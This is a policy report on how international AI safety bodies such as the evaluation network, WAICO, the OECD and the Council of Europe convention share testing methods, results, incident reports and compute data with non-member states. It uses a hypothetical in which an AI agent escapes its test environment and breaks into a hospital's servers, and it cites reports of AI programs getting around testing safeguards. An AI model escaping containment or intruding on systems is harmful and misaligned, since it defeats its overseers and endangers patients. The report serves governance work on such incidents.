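# Engaging non-member states in AI safety information exchange

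## What is exchanged, and who belongs to which body

Governments share some of what they learn about the safety of advanced AI: testing methods, test results, problems found after release, and the location of computing power. They do so through international bodies, a few based on treaties and most on informal agreements. Nearly all of these bodies have limited membership, but models, accidents and the ownership of data centres cross borders. A non-member state is a state outside the body under discussion, even if it belongs to others. Engaging such a state means arranging for information to pass between it and the body through observer status, regular talks or a written agreement on data, or through companies that do business on its territory if its government will not agree to anything.

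In a hypothetical case, a company in country A runs an AI agent, a program that carries out a long task with little supervision, on chips it rents in a data centre in country B. During a test, the agent gets out of the closed environment the company built for it and breaks into a hospital's servers in country C. Of the three countries, only C belongs to the international body that collects reports of such events. C can report what the hospital's technicians saw, such as when the intrusion began, which addresses it came from and which files the agent opened. The company in A has the logs and knows which model it was running and with what instructions. The data-centre firm in B knows who rented the chips and can switch them off. Neither A nor B has promised the body anything, so the body receives a report that leaves out the cause. If A were the member instead of C, the body might get a good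 account of the model but hear nothing about the hospital, and it would get that account only if the company noticed the break-in.

In September 2026, the leaders of more than 20 countries pointed to recent cases of AI programs getting around testing safeguards and into real-world systems. The Jakarta Post's report on their statement gave the example of the July breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

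### Four kinds of information

Evaluation methods are the easiest thing to share. A method sets out how to test what a model can do, including the tasks, the scoring, the number of attempts and the tools the model may use. Government AI safety institutes (public offices that test advanced models), developers, universities and private testing firms all have such methods. Publishing a method usually improves it, because more people look for its flaws. But test questions lose their value once they enter training data, since a model may then recall the answers, and a detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen partly describes how to make one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the evaluation network), called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, works mainly on methods. According to the UK Government's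 *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network's members exchange knowledge on evaluation and measurement so that countries can align on best practice.

Results of tests on particular models are much more sensitive. They are held by the developer and any institute it has agreed to give access. *Safer together*, an article on the network that drew on work by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, before the network's first meeting in November 2024, mentions agreements that Britain and the United States made with several firms, and Singapore's work with the developer Anthropic on adversarial testing across languages and cultures. A result may contain trade secrets or the exact prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, which are as useful to an attacker as to a regulator until the developer fixes the fault. An institute may therefore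 hold a result under the third-party rule, which bars it from passing anything on without the supplier's consent. *Safer together* hopes that institutes will recognise one another's evaluations and spare developers repeated testing. The rule could make this harder, because an institute probably won't rely for long on results whose details it cannot inspect.

An incident report is a structured account of a harm or near miss involving an AI system. These reports are difficult because the data centre operator, the developer, the victim and the victim's national cybersecurity agency each have only part of the information. The reports also become less sensitive over time. In the first days, the security flaw may still be unfixed and lawyers are working out who is liable. A year later, an edited version could be shared with almost anyone, but it would be less useful. *Safer together* therefore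 proposes that institutes set up protocols for data-sharing, joint evaluations and emergency communication before they need them.

Data on compute (specialised chips and the data centres that house them) cover location, chip numbers, owners and large training runs. The data centre's operator knows most of this, though not always what a tenant is training. The chip supplier knows what it sold and to whom, and the state whose export law governs the chips knows what it licensed. The host state, where the data centre stands, has records of the building permit and the power connection, and may never have asked for more. These data vary widely in sensitivity. The location of a large data centre is barely sensitive, because a building with its own substation is difficult to hide. The number of chips inside is commercially and sometimes militarily sensitive, and details of a training run in progress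 are among a developer's most closely guarded information.

### What a state's status means

People use "member", "party" and "signatory" as if they meant the same. They do not, and the difference decides what a state owes.

A member is a state that belongs to an organisation or group under that body's own rules, usually with a vote and a share of the duties. "Party" is a treaty-law term defined in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the standard code on how treaties work. Under Article 2, a party is a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. A "contracting State" has consented to be bound, whether or not the treaty is in force. A signatory has signed the treaty, but under Article 12 signature alone binds a state only if the treaty provides for it or the state otherwise meant it to. Otherwise, to be bound, the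 state must ratify the treaty, which means confirming its consent by a further formal act. Until it ratifies or makes clear that it does not intend to become a party, Article 18 requires it only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

These terms are hard to apply to the newest AI body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China initiated and which has its seat in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called them founding members the same day. By November there were 38 founding members, as Cao and Sun (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. China had just become the first of them to ratify, so most were still only signatories.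 Russia followed with a government decree accepting the agreement. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 as both the date the decree took effect and the date for the agreement itself, which leaves it unclear whether the agreement is in force. If it is not, WAICO has members but no parties. It has still started work, and Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a first summit in Beijing.

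The remaining terms come from the practice of particular bodies and have no fixed meaning in the Vienna Convention. An observer may attend some meetings and see some documents, but has no vote and usually none of a member's duties. An associate takes part in some of a body's projects, with more rights and duties than an observer but short of full membership. A dialogue partner does not attend internal meetings but holds regular talks with the body under an agreed agenda. Members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a Eurasian political and security grouping, propose a dialogue-partner mechanism for AI in a leaders' statement that appears in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. They also propose closer coordination of strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Because the meaning of a title varies between bodies, it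 is safer to ask which documents a state may see and what it must hand over than to rely on its title.

### Why an outsider owes nothing

The general rule, in Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, is that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. A third state is any state that is not a party to the treaty, so a signatory that has yet to ratify is also a third state, though it has a duty under Article 18. Lawyers know the rule by the Latin maxim *pacta tertiis nec nocent nec prosunt* (agreements neither harm nor benefit third parties). The legal commentary *Article 34 General rule regarding third States* traces the rule to the sovereignty and independence of states, and treats it as the negative side of the principle that parties must keep their agreements.

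A treaty can give a third state rights more easily than it can impose obligations on it, because the two require different forms of consent. For an obligation, Article 35 requires that the parties intend to create it and that the third state expressly accept it in writing. For a right, Article 36 requires that the parties intend to grant it to that state, to a group that includes it, or to all states, and that the third state assent. That assent is presumed unless the state indicates otherwise or the treaty provides otherwise.

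States that made a treaty on AI incident reports could open their database to every government without requiring non-members to sign, but they could not compel non-members to file reports. They could set conditions of access, such as confidentiality, because Article 36(2) requires a state exercising a right that a treaty gives to non-parties to comply with the conditions for its exercise. A standing duty to report one's own incidents, however, would probably amount to an obligation and so need written acceptance under Article 35. Conditions of access may be the closest thing to leverage over non-members that the law of treaties offers, and they influence only states that want the data.

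The rule has limits, as *Article 34 General rule regarding third States* acknowledges. Article 38 allows a treaty rule to bind outsiders as customary law once states generally follow it and regard it as law. Reporting on AI seems far too new for that. The rule also does not stop the parties from agreeing among themselves how to treat outsiders, for example on what terms to sell them chips.

Most AI bodies, however, create no treaty obligations for anyone. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes their commitments as soft law, which has no legal force, and argues that despite talk of including companies and civil society, states still decide what goes on the agenda, what they agree to and what they carry out. The evaluation network is one of these bodies, so a member that withholds a test result breaks no treaty, and Article 34 has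 little relevance.

Informal bodies also separate insiders from outsiders. Insiders receive invitations and early drafts, take part in joint tests, and have colleagues who answer their calls. Outsiders have none of these, and they have not made even a soft promise to reply to requests. Informal bodies rely on habit and trust instead of the legal duties a treaty would impose, and these develop only among participants. According to Natorski, only a handful of states take an active and continuous part in the most important international work on AI governance. However, an informal body can admit a newcomer without amending a treaty or waiting for parliaments.

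### The bodies and their members

The table lists the main bodies and their members, as far as membership can be established in December 2026. The Gulf states are Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, drew up a convention on AI that non-European states may also join. In the preamble to this convention, *Tekoälyä ja ihmisoikeuksia, demokratiaa ja oikeusvaltioperiaatetta koskeva Euroopan neuvoston puiteyleissopimus*, the signatories recognise the value of extending their cooperation to states that share the same values. The UN General Assembly's *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025), the Russian text of resolution 79/325, contains the terms of an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance.

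| Body | Members | Binding? | What it exchanges | United States | China | India | Gulf states | Position dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation network | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US | No | Evaluation methods | In | Out | Out | Out | December 2025 |
| WAICO | 38 founding members, among them Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa | For states that ratify, once in force | Experience, technology, national strategies, capacity building | Out | In | Not among the 37 known names | Oman in; no other among the 37 known names | November 2026 |
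| Council of Europe AI convention | European and other states that join | For its parties | Cooperation on AI, human rights and democracy | Signed | Not signed | Not signed | None signed | September 2024 |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Dialogue open to UN member states; panel of experts | No | Scientific assessments, policy discussion | UN member | UN member | UN member | UN members | August 2025 |
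| OECD | Mostly high-income democracies | AI principles not binding | Policy data, monitoring of AI incidents | In | Out | Out | Out | Long-standing |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, UK, US; the EU takes part | No | A code of conduct for AI developers | In | Out | Out | Out | Long-standing |
| SCO | China, India, Russia, Pakistan and others | AI statement not binding | Strategies, governance rules, technical standards | Out | In | In | None a full member | Long-standing |
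| European Union | 27 states | Yes, through the AI Act | Companies' reports of serious incidents | Out | Out | Out | Out | Long-standing |

The WAICO line is pieced together from several sources. The most complete list of the first 29 signatories is in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, an article on a popular cars and technology site. The list matches the count of 10 African and 12 Asian signatories in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), and Ameerudheen (2026), in *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body*, confirms the one Gulf signature. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) adds eight more from the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. That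 makes 37, one short of the official figure, so the absence of India, Saudi Arabia or the Emirates is very likely but not certain. The United States had still not joined in mid-November, when China's ambassador in Washington publicly invited it to, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

Some entries are more reliable than others. The evaluation network's list is a year old, and a state may have joined since. The Council of Europe entry reflects the day the convention opened for signature. UN membership gives a government access to the Global Dialogue but does not guarantee that it participates actively.

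Kenya is the only state known to belong to both the evaluation network and WAICO. Of these bodies, the United States and China meet only in the UN's, where the discussion is broadest and probably least technically detailed. India and most Gulf states belong to neither of the two organisations that deal only with AI, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are building data centres on a large scale.

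The "what it exchanges" column matters as much as the membership columns. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and services among WAICO's aims, and Klerk.ru adds the exchange of experience, the alignment of national strategies, and joint research and education. Neither account mentions a duty to report incidents or disclose compute, and neither does the evaluation network's announcement. A state could join both bodies and still have no obligation to tell anyone about the break-in at the hospital.

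### Reasons to reach outsiders, and reasons for care

The simplest reason to engage non-member states is that their data are missing. A body that receives reports only from its members will mistake their incidents for a picture of the whole world. If most members have strong cybersecurity agencies and most non-members do not, the body will also see mainly the incidents that skilled people detected. Its count of compute will entirely omit data centres in states that report to nobody.

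Non-member states face the same risks. Their hospitals and banks use the same models, and a government that never hears of a fault cannot guard against it. *Safer together* argues that an incident in one region could have effects worldwide. It recommends that the network engage coalitions whose members lack the capacity or the intention to set up their own institutes, naming the African Union, ASEAN and a China-BRICS centre for AI cooperation. There is some sign that governments see the risk as shared. South Africa and Kenya, both WAICO signatories, signed the September 2026 statement alongside Germany, Canada and Australia, though The Jakarta Post reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

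Sharing with non-members also increases the risk of leaks, because every additional holder of a document adds a network that could be breached and officials who may pass it on. *Safer together* lists the handling of sensitive data among the significant obstacles to cooperation between institutes that already work together. The third-party rule is weaker with an outsider, because a member that breaks a confidence risks its place in the group, while an outsider risks only an arrangement that it may not value much. The harm depends heavily on what leaks. A leaked evaluation method is usually a nuisance, but a list of prompts that defeat a widely used model's safeguards could do damage the same day.

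The other worry is that outsiders will take the benefits and leave the duties to members. If a state can read every report without filing any, it has less reason to join, and the members who do the reporting will start to doubt that membership is worthwhile. This would be a serious objection under a treaty with inspections and mandatory reporting. It is weaker for the evaluation network, whose members have almost no legal duties, because an outsider who uses a published method is doing roughly what the members do.

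Such an exchange is awkward because the two sides want different things. Members mostly lack the outsider's incident reports and compute data. In return, the outsider is likely to ask for the results of tests on the models its own citizens are using, which is the information members most need to keep from leaking.

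## Observer and associate status

WAICO is inviting states to join outright, whereas older bodies often admit a non-member as an observer first. Members give up little by doing this, because they control the agenda and can ask the observer to leave when something sensitive comes up. The value to the observer depends on terms that the word "observer" does not specify: who issues the invitation, how long it lasts, which meetings and papers it covers, whether the observer may speak, what it owes in return, and how the arrangement ends.

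The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 members, has written answers to nearly all of these questions. Its rules are a useful basis for comparison because the evaluation network has published almost no answers of its own.

### Three kinds of guest at the OECD

OECD governments do most of their joint work in committees and working parties. The Digital Policy Committee is responsible for AI, including the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a non-binding standard. It set up a Working Party on AI Governance in 2022. In a resolution on partnerships, the OECD (2022) divided the non-member states that take part in such bodies into Invitees, Participants and Associates. The resolution does not open the OECD's Council, where member governments take the final decisions, to these states.

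An OECD committee that wants to include a non-member state must name the state and its proposed status in a plan, which the Council must approve by mutual agreement. A state may also apply on its own initiative, but a single member can block the application by objecting within 15 days. Committees may bring in the OECD's five Key Partners (Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa) as Invitees or Participants without asking the Council first. China and India could therefore take part in the AI working party as soon as it chose to include them.

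Under the definitions used so far, an Invitee is clearly an observer. It attends one meeting at a time, sometimes only for particular agenda items. It pays nothing, speaks if the chair allows it, and takes no part in decisions. The body's conclusions do not bind it.

Participants may attend all of an OECD body's non-confidential meetings for an open-ended period, though the body reviews the arrangement every two years. They can speak and propose agenda items. In return, they must contribute actively to the work, "including by providing the information which the body may require", and pay an annual fee. In 2024 the fee was €13,800 for a committee or €4,700 for a working party alone, and it rises with French inflation. The body's conclusions bind only those Participants that expressly agree to them.

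By contrast, the body's conclusions bind an Associate unless it objects. An Associate takes part in the body's decisions, which in effect gives it a vote, and it can sit on the bureau, the small group that steers the work. The entry requirements are also stricter. The candidate must adhere to the legal instruments that the committee lists, show that its policies match the committee's standards, and supply the statistics the body needs for its databases. The standard fee for a committee in 2024 was either €26,000 or €65,800, at the committee's choice. The Council may allow a body to call its Associates "members".

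The chair can exclude Invitees and Participants from any discussion by marking it as confidential, and the chair of the Council can also close discussions to them. Like Associates, they are excluded from discussions on admitting new OECD members. They also cannot attend discussions on whether another country may adhere to a legal instrument that they have not adhered to themselves. The resolution contains no separate rule on papers, but a state excluded from a discussion probably would not receive the documents for it. For example, if a member wanted to present unpublished test results on a model that Indian hospitals use, the chair could keep them from India by marking the discussion as confidential, even if India had paid its fees and attended every open meeting for years.

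An Invitee's status ends with the meeting. Either side can end Participant or Associate status with 12 months' notice. A committee can suspend a Participant or Associate sooner, but only for failing to meet its obligations repeatedly or for at least a year. The Council may then end the status. One leaked paper might not be grounds for suspension, so a member worried about a guest's discretion would do better to rely on the chair than on the threat of expulsion.

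### Endorsing a text without taking a seat

A state can also associate itself with the OECD's work on AI without attending meetings, by adhering to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, which is open to non-members. Adherents agree to promote and implement five principles, including transparency, safety and accountability, and to follow five recommendations on national policy and international co-operation. Saudi Arabia adhered in June 2025. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) counted it among ten adherents from outside the OECD.

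Adherence does little for the flow of information. The transparency principle covers what developers and operators tell users and people affected by a system, and does not set up reporting between governments. The OECD's online AI Policy Observatory has a database of national strategies and policies that countries can update, which is useful for comparing laws but not for tracing a break-in at a hospital.

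Adherence is more valuable as a step towards further participation. It can satisfy one of the conditions for Associate status, and it lets a partner remain present when a committee discusses another country's adherence. India has a different route through the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental initiative. India was its chair in July 2024, when the partnership joined with the OECD to put the OECD's principles into practice.

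The G7's equivalent is the Hiroshima Process Friends Group, which Japan launched in May 2024 to gather support for the G7's guiding principles and code of conduct for AI developers. It started with 49 countries and regions, including the G7 members, and passed 50 within about a year. A government joins by declaring support and doesn't have to pay a fee or promise reports, which probably explains why the group grew so large so quickly. The group offers little help in learning what happens inside non-member states beyond a list of officials who have agreed to be contacted.

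### The evaluation network's unwritten door

The evaluation network began with a Statement of Intent that governments issued at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Germany and Italy signed it but take part only through the EU, while Kenya became one of the ten initial members without having signed. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) noted these differences shortly before the first meeting in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a commentary for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They found no formal procedure for determining eligibility or making decisions, and they thought the network was better described as a gathering of separate bodies than as a body itself.

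The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) names the ten founders and four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. It has no rules on observers, admission or leaving. Under "inclusion", the institutes plan to engage countries in all regions by sharing information and technical tools "where appropriate". Similar qualifiers appear throughout the statement. For example, the institutes intend to share results from their domestic evaluations with one another "as appropriate", so even full members are not guaranteed to see them.

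In practice, outsiders attend as guests of whoever organises a meeting. Adan and colleagues mention that the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, had hinted at inviting Chinese scientists to San Francisco. Inviting a scientist lets the host avoid deciding what status to give the scientist's government, and it creates no further commitment. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American member institute, reports in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the guests at the December 2025 meeting in San Diego were from industry and other technical organisations. A private testing firm can therefore have more access to the network's discussions than the government of a large non-member state.

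The network's change of name that month did not alter its membership, and Britain became coordinator for 2026. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2026, lists the same ten members and says they would next meet at the India AI Impact Summit. India, the summit's host, is not on the list. It is also absent from UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which reports on a later meeting in Seoul. Up to that meeting, neither India nor anyone else had joined, and neither announcement mentions an observer status. The members may have an unpublished understanding about guests, in which case a state that wants to apply cannot know what it would have to show.

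A non-member can still use what the network publishes, which became a fair amount in 2026. The February document sets out eight points of agreement on how to run an evaluation. Evaluators should fix the objective before building the test, describe their methods so others can repeat the work, check transcripts for errors, and give uncertainty estimates. They should also test in more than one language, because a model's safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use it. The network's first full guidance document, which coincided with the Seoul meeting, is for third-party evaluators (testers outside the company that built the model). It covers the choice of benchmarks, the settings and scoring rules that make two evaluations comparable, the logs to keep, and capability elicitation (trying to draw out a model's best performance).

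Individual members also published papers. The French institute's paper may be the most useful to a small government because it covers what to test when money, time and computing power are short. It recommends first identifying the decision the test will inform, then starting with light tests and going deeper only if they find something. A ministry with three engineers and no agreement with any developer could follow this advice immediately.

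The institutes have been fairly open about what they keep back. In February the network listed what evaluators should and should not share as an unresolved question. Canada's institute then argued, as UK AISI summarises it, for as much transparency as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, combined with "selective disclosure". Evaluators would withhold test data on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber hazards, and what they had learned about getting past a model's safeguards. Under that approach, an outside government sees what the public sees but misses the informal exchange between institutes. There is no public record of how much the institutes share informally, so the loss is hard to estimate.

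### A proposal for three tiers

Adan and colleagues wanted the network to replace this informality with three grades of membership. Countries with an established safety institute or an equivalent body would be core members. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything the network shares, and in return they would help run it and maintain strong cybersecurity. Countries whose government work on AI safety is just beginning would be associate members. They could join working groups, use selected resources and follow some decisions without voting, but would have to contribute actively and share information. Observers, which could include other governments, international organisations, universities and companies, would join particular projects and give expert advice.

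The argument for observer and associate status is that members need not choose between fully admitting a country and excluding it. Adan and colleagues point out that China and the United Arab Emirates develop AI close to the frontier but are not members, and that no country is immune to the risks. They also acknowledge that newcomers may have less expertise or weaker security, and that existing members may refuse to work with rivals. For China, they suggest associate status, or observer status for selected institutions and individuals, such as the Shanghai AI Lab or scholars at Tsinghua University. Britain took a similar approach at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, inviting Chinese officials to only some meetings.

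The proposal gives little detail on who would decide each state's status. Core members would set the criteria for observers. The criterion for associates is early-stage government work, but the proposal names no person or committee to apply it. Since the founders would fill most of the core tier, they would in effect decide the status of other states, and Adan and colleagues expect some states to resent the status they receive. By contrast, an applicant rejected by the OECD can find out which procedure it failed.

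The associate tier also combines governments that have little experience with capable states that core members distrust, because Adan and colleagues suggest using the same status for countries with weak cybersecurity or difficult politics. Inexperienced governments mostly need training, software and someone to call, all of which are cheap and safe to provide. China would have little use for these and would be more interested in results and testing techniques, which core members would want to withhold. If both groups draw on one pool of "selected" resources, members will probably limit it to what they are willing to show China, and inexperienced governments will get less than members could safely give them.

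A lower tier might gain a country little over having no status at all, because the pool of information shared across the network would be fairly small. Adan and colleagues consider it safe to share, among other things, accounts of how a country set up its institute, lists of which models to test and for what, evaluation software, and definitions of an incident. The network has since published some of its thinking on evaluation online, where non-members can read it too. Adan and colleagues advise against giving the whole network access to unreleased models, since developers would object and the network cannot enforce promises. They think methods for testing national security risks might be best kept among institutes whose countries already share intelligence, as Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia do. Kenya, though a founding member, would probably be excluded along with the associates.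 The most sensitive material would still move between pairs of governments, whatever tiers the network adopted.

Short-term working groups are the part of the plan most worth trying, and they need no tiers. Adan and colleagues recommend building each group around one product, such as a particular safety test, and see these groups as the natural place to try out new participants. If a partnership goes badly, the problems end with the project. India would be an obvious candidate for a group on languages. Its engineers could test how well safeguards work in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali, giving members findings they could not easily produce themselves.

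None of the network's 2026 announcements mentions membership tiers. American policy may be one obstacle to creating them. NIST describes the aims of US participation as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence", which suggests little interest in admitting a Chinese associate.

### The Council of Europe's convention

Unlike the OECD and the network, the Council of Europe's convention on AI has a treaty provision on exchanging information with states outside it. It also shows that a treaty can take a long time to become useful.

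Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped to draft its treaty on artificial intelligence. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) lists them as Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Article 30 of the treaty, which opened for signature in Vilnius (Council of Europe, 2024), allows any state that took part in the drafting to sign at any time. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed. The other six still can, and Article 36 entitles them to notice of signatures, ratifications, amendments and withdrawals whether or not they sign.

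States that did not take part in negotiating the convention, including India, China and Saudi Arabia, face a much harder route to joining it. Under Article 31, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers can invite them to accede only once the convention is in force and all parties consent, so any one party could keep a state out indefinitely.

The convention is not in force. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) showed 21 signatories and one ratification, which the EU deposited on 15 May 2026. Five signatories must ratify, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, and the EU does not count towards those three. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If these conditions are met in December 2026,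 it will take effect on 1 April 2027. Until it does, it has no parties as the Vienna Convention defines them, and no state can be invited to accede.

*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, gives some reasons for the delay. Ratification can require a parliamentary vote, agreement between ministries and a review of domestic law, while signing is enough to earn a government credit for supporting the treaty. Entry into force would also start the Conference of the Parties, a standing body that would interpret the convention and monitor how the parties carry it out. It could not punish anyone, but over time it might create expectations that some governments would rather avoid.

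Under Article 25 of the convention, parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" with one another on aspects of AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The article encourages but does not oblige them to involve non-party states in these exchanges, where appropriate, and to help such states act in line with the convention and join it.

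The convention generally excludes research on AI systems not yet available for use, but Article 3 preserves the exchange of information under Article 25, which expressly covers risks that arise in research. An incident in which an AI agent escaped during a test and broke into a hospital's systems could therefore fall within Article 25. The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, so a government that wanted to withhold information about an incident could argue that one of these exceptions applied.

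The treaty has no article on observers. The Conference of the Parties will write its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and any right for outsiders to attend or receive papers would have to come from those rules. Parties must report within two years of joining, and periodically afterwards, on how they apply the convention to government bodies and private companies. Parties from outside the Council of Europe must also help fund the Conference. A party can leave on about three months' notice, much faster than an OECD Participant can.

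### Saudi Arabia in each position

Saudi Arabia, which has a large data-centre programme, is a good test case. It adheres to the OECD Recommendation, so that row of the table is factual. The other rows are hypothetical and show what it would receive and owe if it held each status.

| Status | What it would receive | What it would owe | Where information would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherent to the OECD AI Recommendation | Recognition; a place in discussions of other countries' adherence, if also an OECD partner | Promotion of the principles; not legally binding | No seat at meetings |
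| Friend of the Hiroshima Process | Contacts and events | A declaration of support | The G7's own meetings |
| OECD Invitee | One meeting, or part of one; speaks if the chair allows | A contribution to the discussion; no fee | Confidential items |
| OECD Participant | All open meetings; the right to speak and propose agenda items | Active work, information the body requires, and a fee (€4,700 for a working party in 2024) | Confidential items |
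| OECD Associate | A share in decisions and a possible place on the bureau | The same, plus adherence to listed instruments, statistics and a higher fee | Talks on new members; anything the invitation excludes |
| Guest of the evaluation network | The sessions the host chooses | Nothing in writing | Wherever the host decides |
| Observer under the tier proposal | Particular projects and selected resources | Expert advice | Decisions; most shared resources |
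| Associate under the tier proposal | Working groups and selected resources; follows some decisions without a vote | Active work and information for the common stock | Votes; sensitive results and methods |
| Core member under the tier proposal | A vote and all shared resources | Help with running the network; strong cybersecurity | Material that pairs of governments keep to themselves |
| Non-party to the Council of Europe convention, once in force | Whatever the parties choose to share | Nothing | Wherever the parties decide |
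| Party to that convention, after an invitation | Exchanges under Article 25; a seat in the Conference | Exchange of information as appropriate, periodic reports and a financial contribution | Defence; national security, if a party invokes it |

None of these positions carries an explicit duty to report an AI incident or disclose computing power. The OECD Participant's duty comes closest, because the OECD body chooses what information to request. If the AI working party asked its Participants how many large data centres they host and who operates them, Saudi Arabia as a Participant would already have agreed to provide that information. The penalty for not answering would be the loss of a seat that cost €4,700 a year in 2024, and a government that valued its operators' secrets more could give up the seat.

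## Dialogue with states in other groupings

A government that leads an organisation of its own may refuse observer status in another because it would be junior to the members. A dialogue avoids the question of rank. Each side keeps its memberships and rules, and the two agree on an agenda, a contact point at each end, and what each will disclose. However, a dialogue partner usually hears only the position that members settled on beforehand, while an observer at an open OECD meeting can listen to members arguing with one another.

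### How ASEAN does it

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a regional grouping of eleven states, has held formal dialogues with outsiders since the 1970s. Article 44 of its charter distinguishes dialogue partners from observers. ASEAN's foreign ministers can make an outsider a Dialogue Partner, a Sectoral Dialogue Partner (for a narrower range of subjects), a Development Partner, a Special Observer or a Guest. Papua New Guinea is a Special Observer. The Dialogue Partners are Australia, Britain, Canada, China, the European Union, India, Japan, New Zealand, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Several governments that will not sit together in an AI body therefore have the same standing with ASEAN.

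One ASEAN member acts as country coordinator for each dialogue partner, in rotation. The partner can accredit an ambassador to ASEAN, which gives both sides a known contact. Officials meet during the year, and ASEAN's foreign ministers meet the partners after holding their own meeting, where they can agree on what to say. The two sides also draw up a plan of action, normally for five years.

These plans consist mostly of projects and areas for cooperation. They give ASEAN and its partners a routine for talking but no general duty to hand over information, so an AI dialogue based on them would need to add one. In the case of the hospital break-in, two groupings might promise that if an attack on one side's territory appears to come from a data centre on the other's, the second side will find out within 48 hours which company rented the chips and ask it to stop. They could keep this promise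 without holding shared meetings or revealing test results, but each side would need a government office with the authority to make the inquiry.

ASEAN also has its own AI body, the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which its leaders backed at their October 2025 summit in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia, that year's chair, initiated it. The network is meant to help members share knowledge about AI safety and develop the skills to test models, which few of them have. ASEAN Dialogue Partner status does not include a seat in the network. However, the ASEAN Charter lets ASEAN bodies invite outsiders to meetings and joint activities without giving them any status, so a Japanese or Chinese laboratory could teach a course or join a test. No outside government is known to hold a regular place in the network, though its practices are still new.

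The network may matter more because of who is already in it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that Indonesia and Laos signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026, and Fudan University names Brunei and Vietnam among the states that followed. Singapore belongs to the evaluation network. Officials from both groupings can therefore meet as fellow members of ASEAN, without either grouping having to invite the other. Russia, which is outside ASEAN, also promotes its approach to AI governance there, as well as through the UN, the SCO and BRICS, a grouping of large emerging economies, according to Klerk.ru.

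### WAICO from proposal to ratification

China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation on 26 July 2025. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents the proposal as a response to poorer countries' calls to narrow the digital divide. No other country formally announced that it would join for almost a year, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Support was building in bilateral meetings, however, and Vladimir Putin backed the plan in talks with Xi Jinping in February 2026, the Russian news agency Interfax (2026) reported.

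According to the Beijing news portal Qianlong (2026), eight more states had joined the 29 signatories of 16 July 2026 by the end of that month. One further signature brought the total to 38. On 6 November the Standing Committee of China's parliament decided to ratify, and Beijing Daily (2026) published the decision the same day.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. At the conference that followed, he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi launched in 2023 and said that every nation needed a seat at the table, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence helps China's claim that WAICO supplements the UN, but WAICO is not a UN body. China describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

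Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement, Klerk.ru reports. The public summaries give the most detail on WAICO's aims. RCC, a body for communications administrations in the former Soviet region, lists wider access to AI, harmonised technical standards, interoperable systems and support for open-source software. According to the Kazakh news site Zakon.kz (2026), the Kazakh government's draft described common approaches to governance and safe development "exclusively for civilian purposes". If the signed text keeps that limit, an incident involving a military system would fall outside WAICO's remit.

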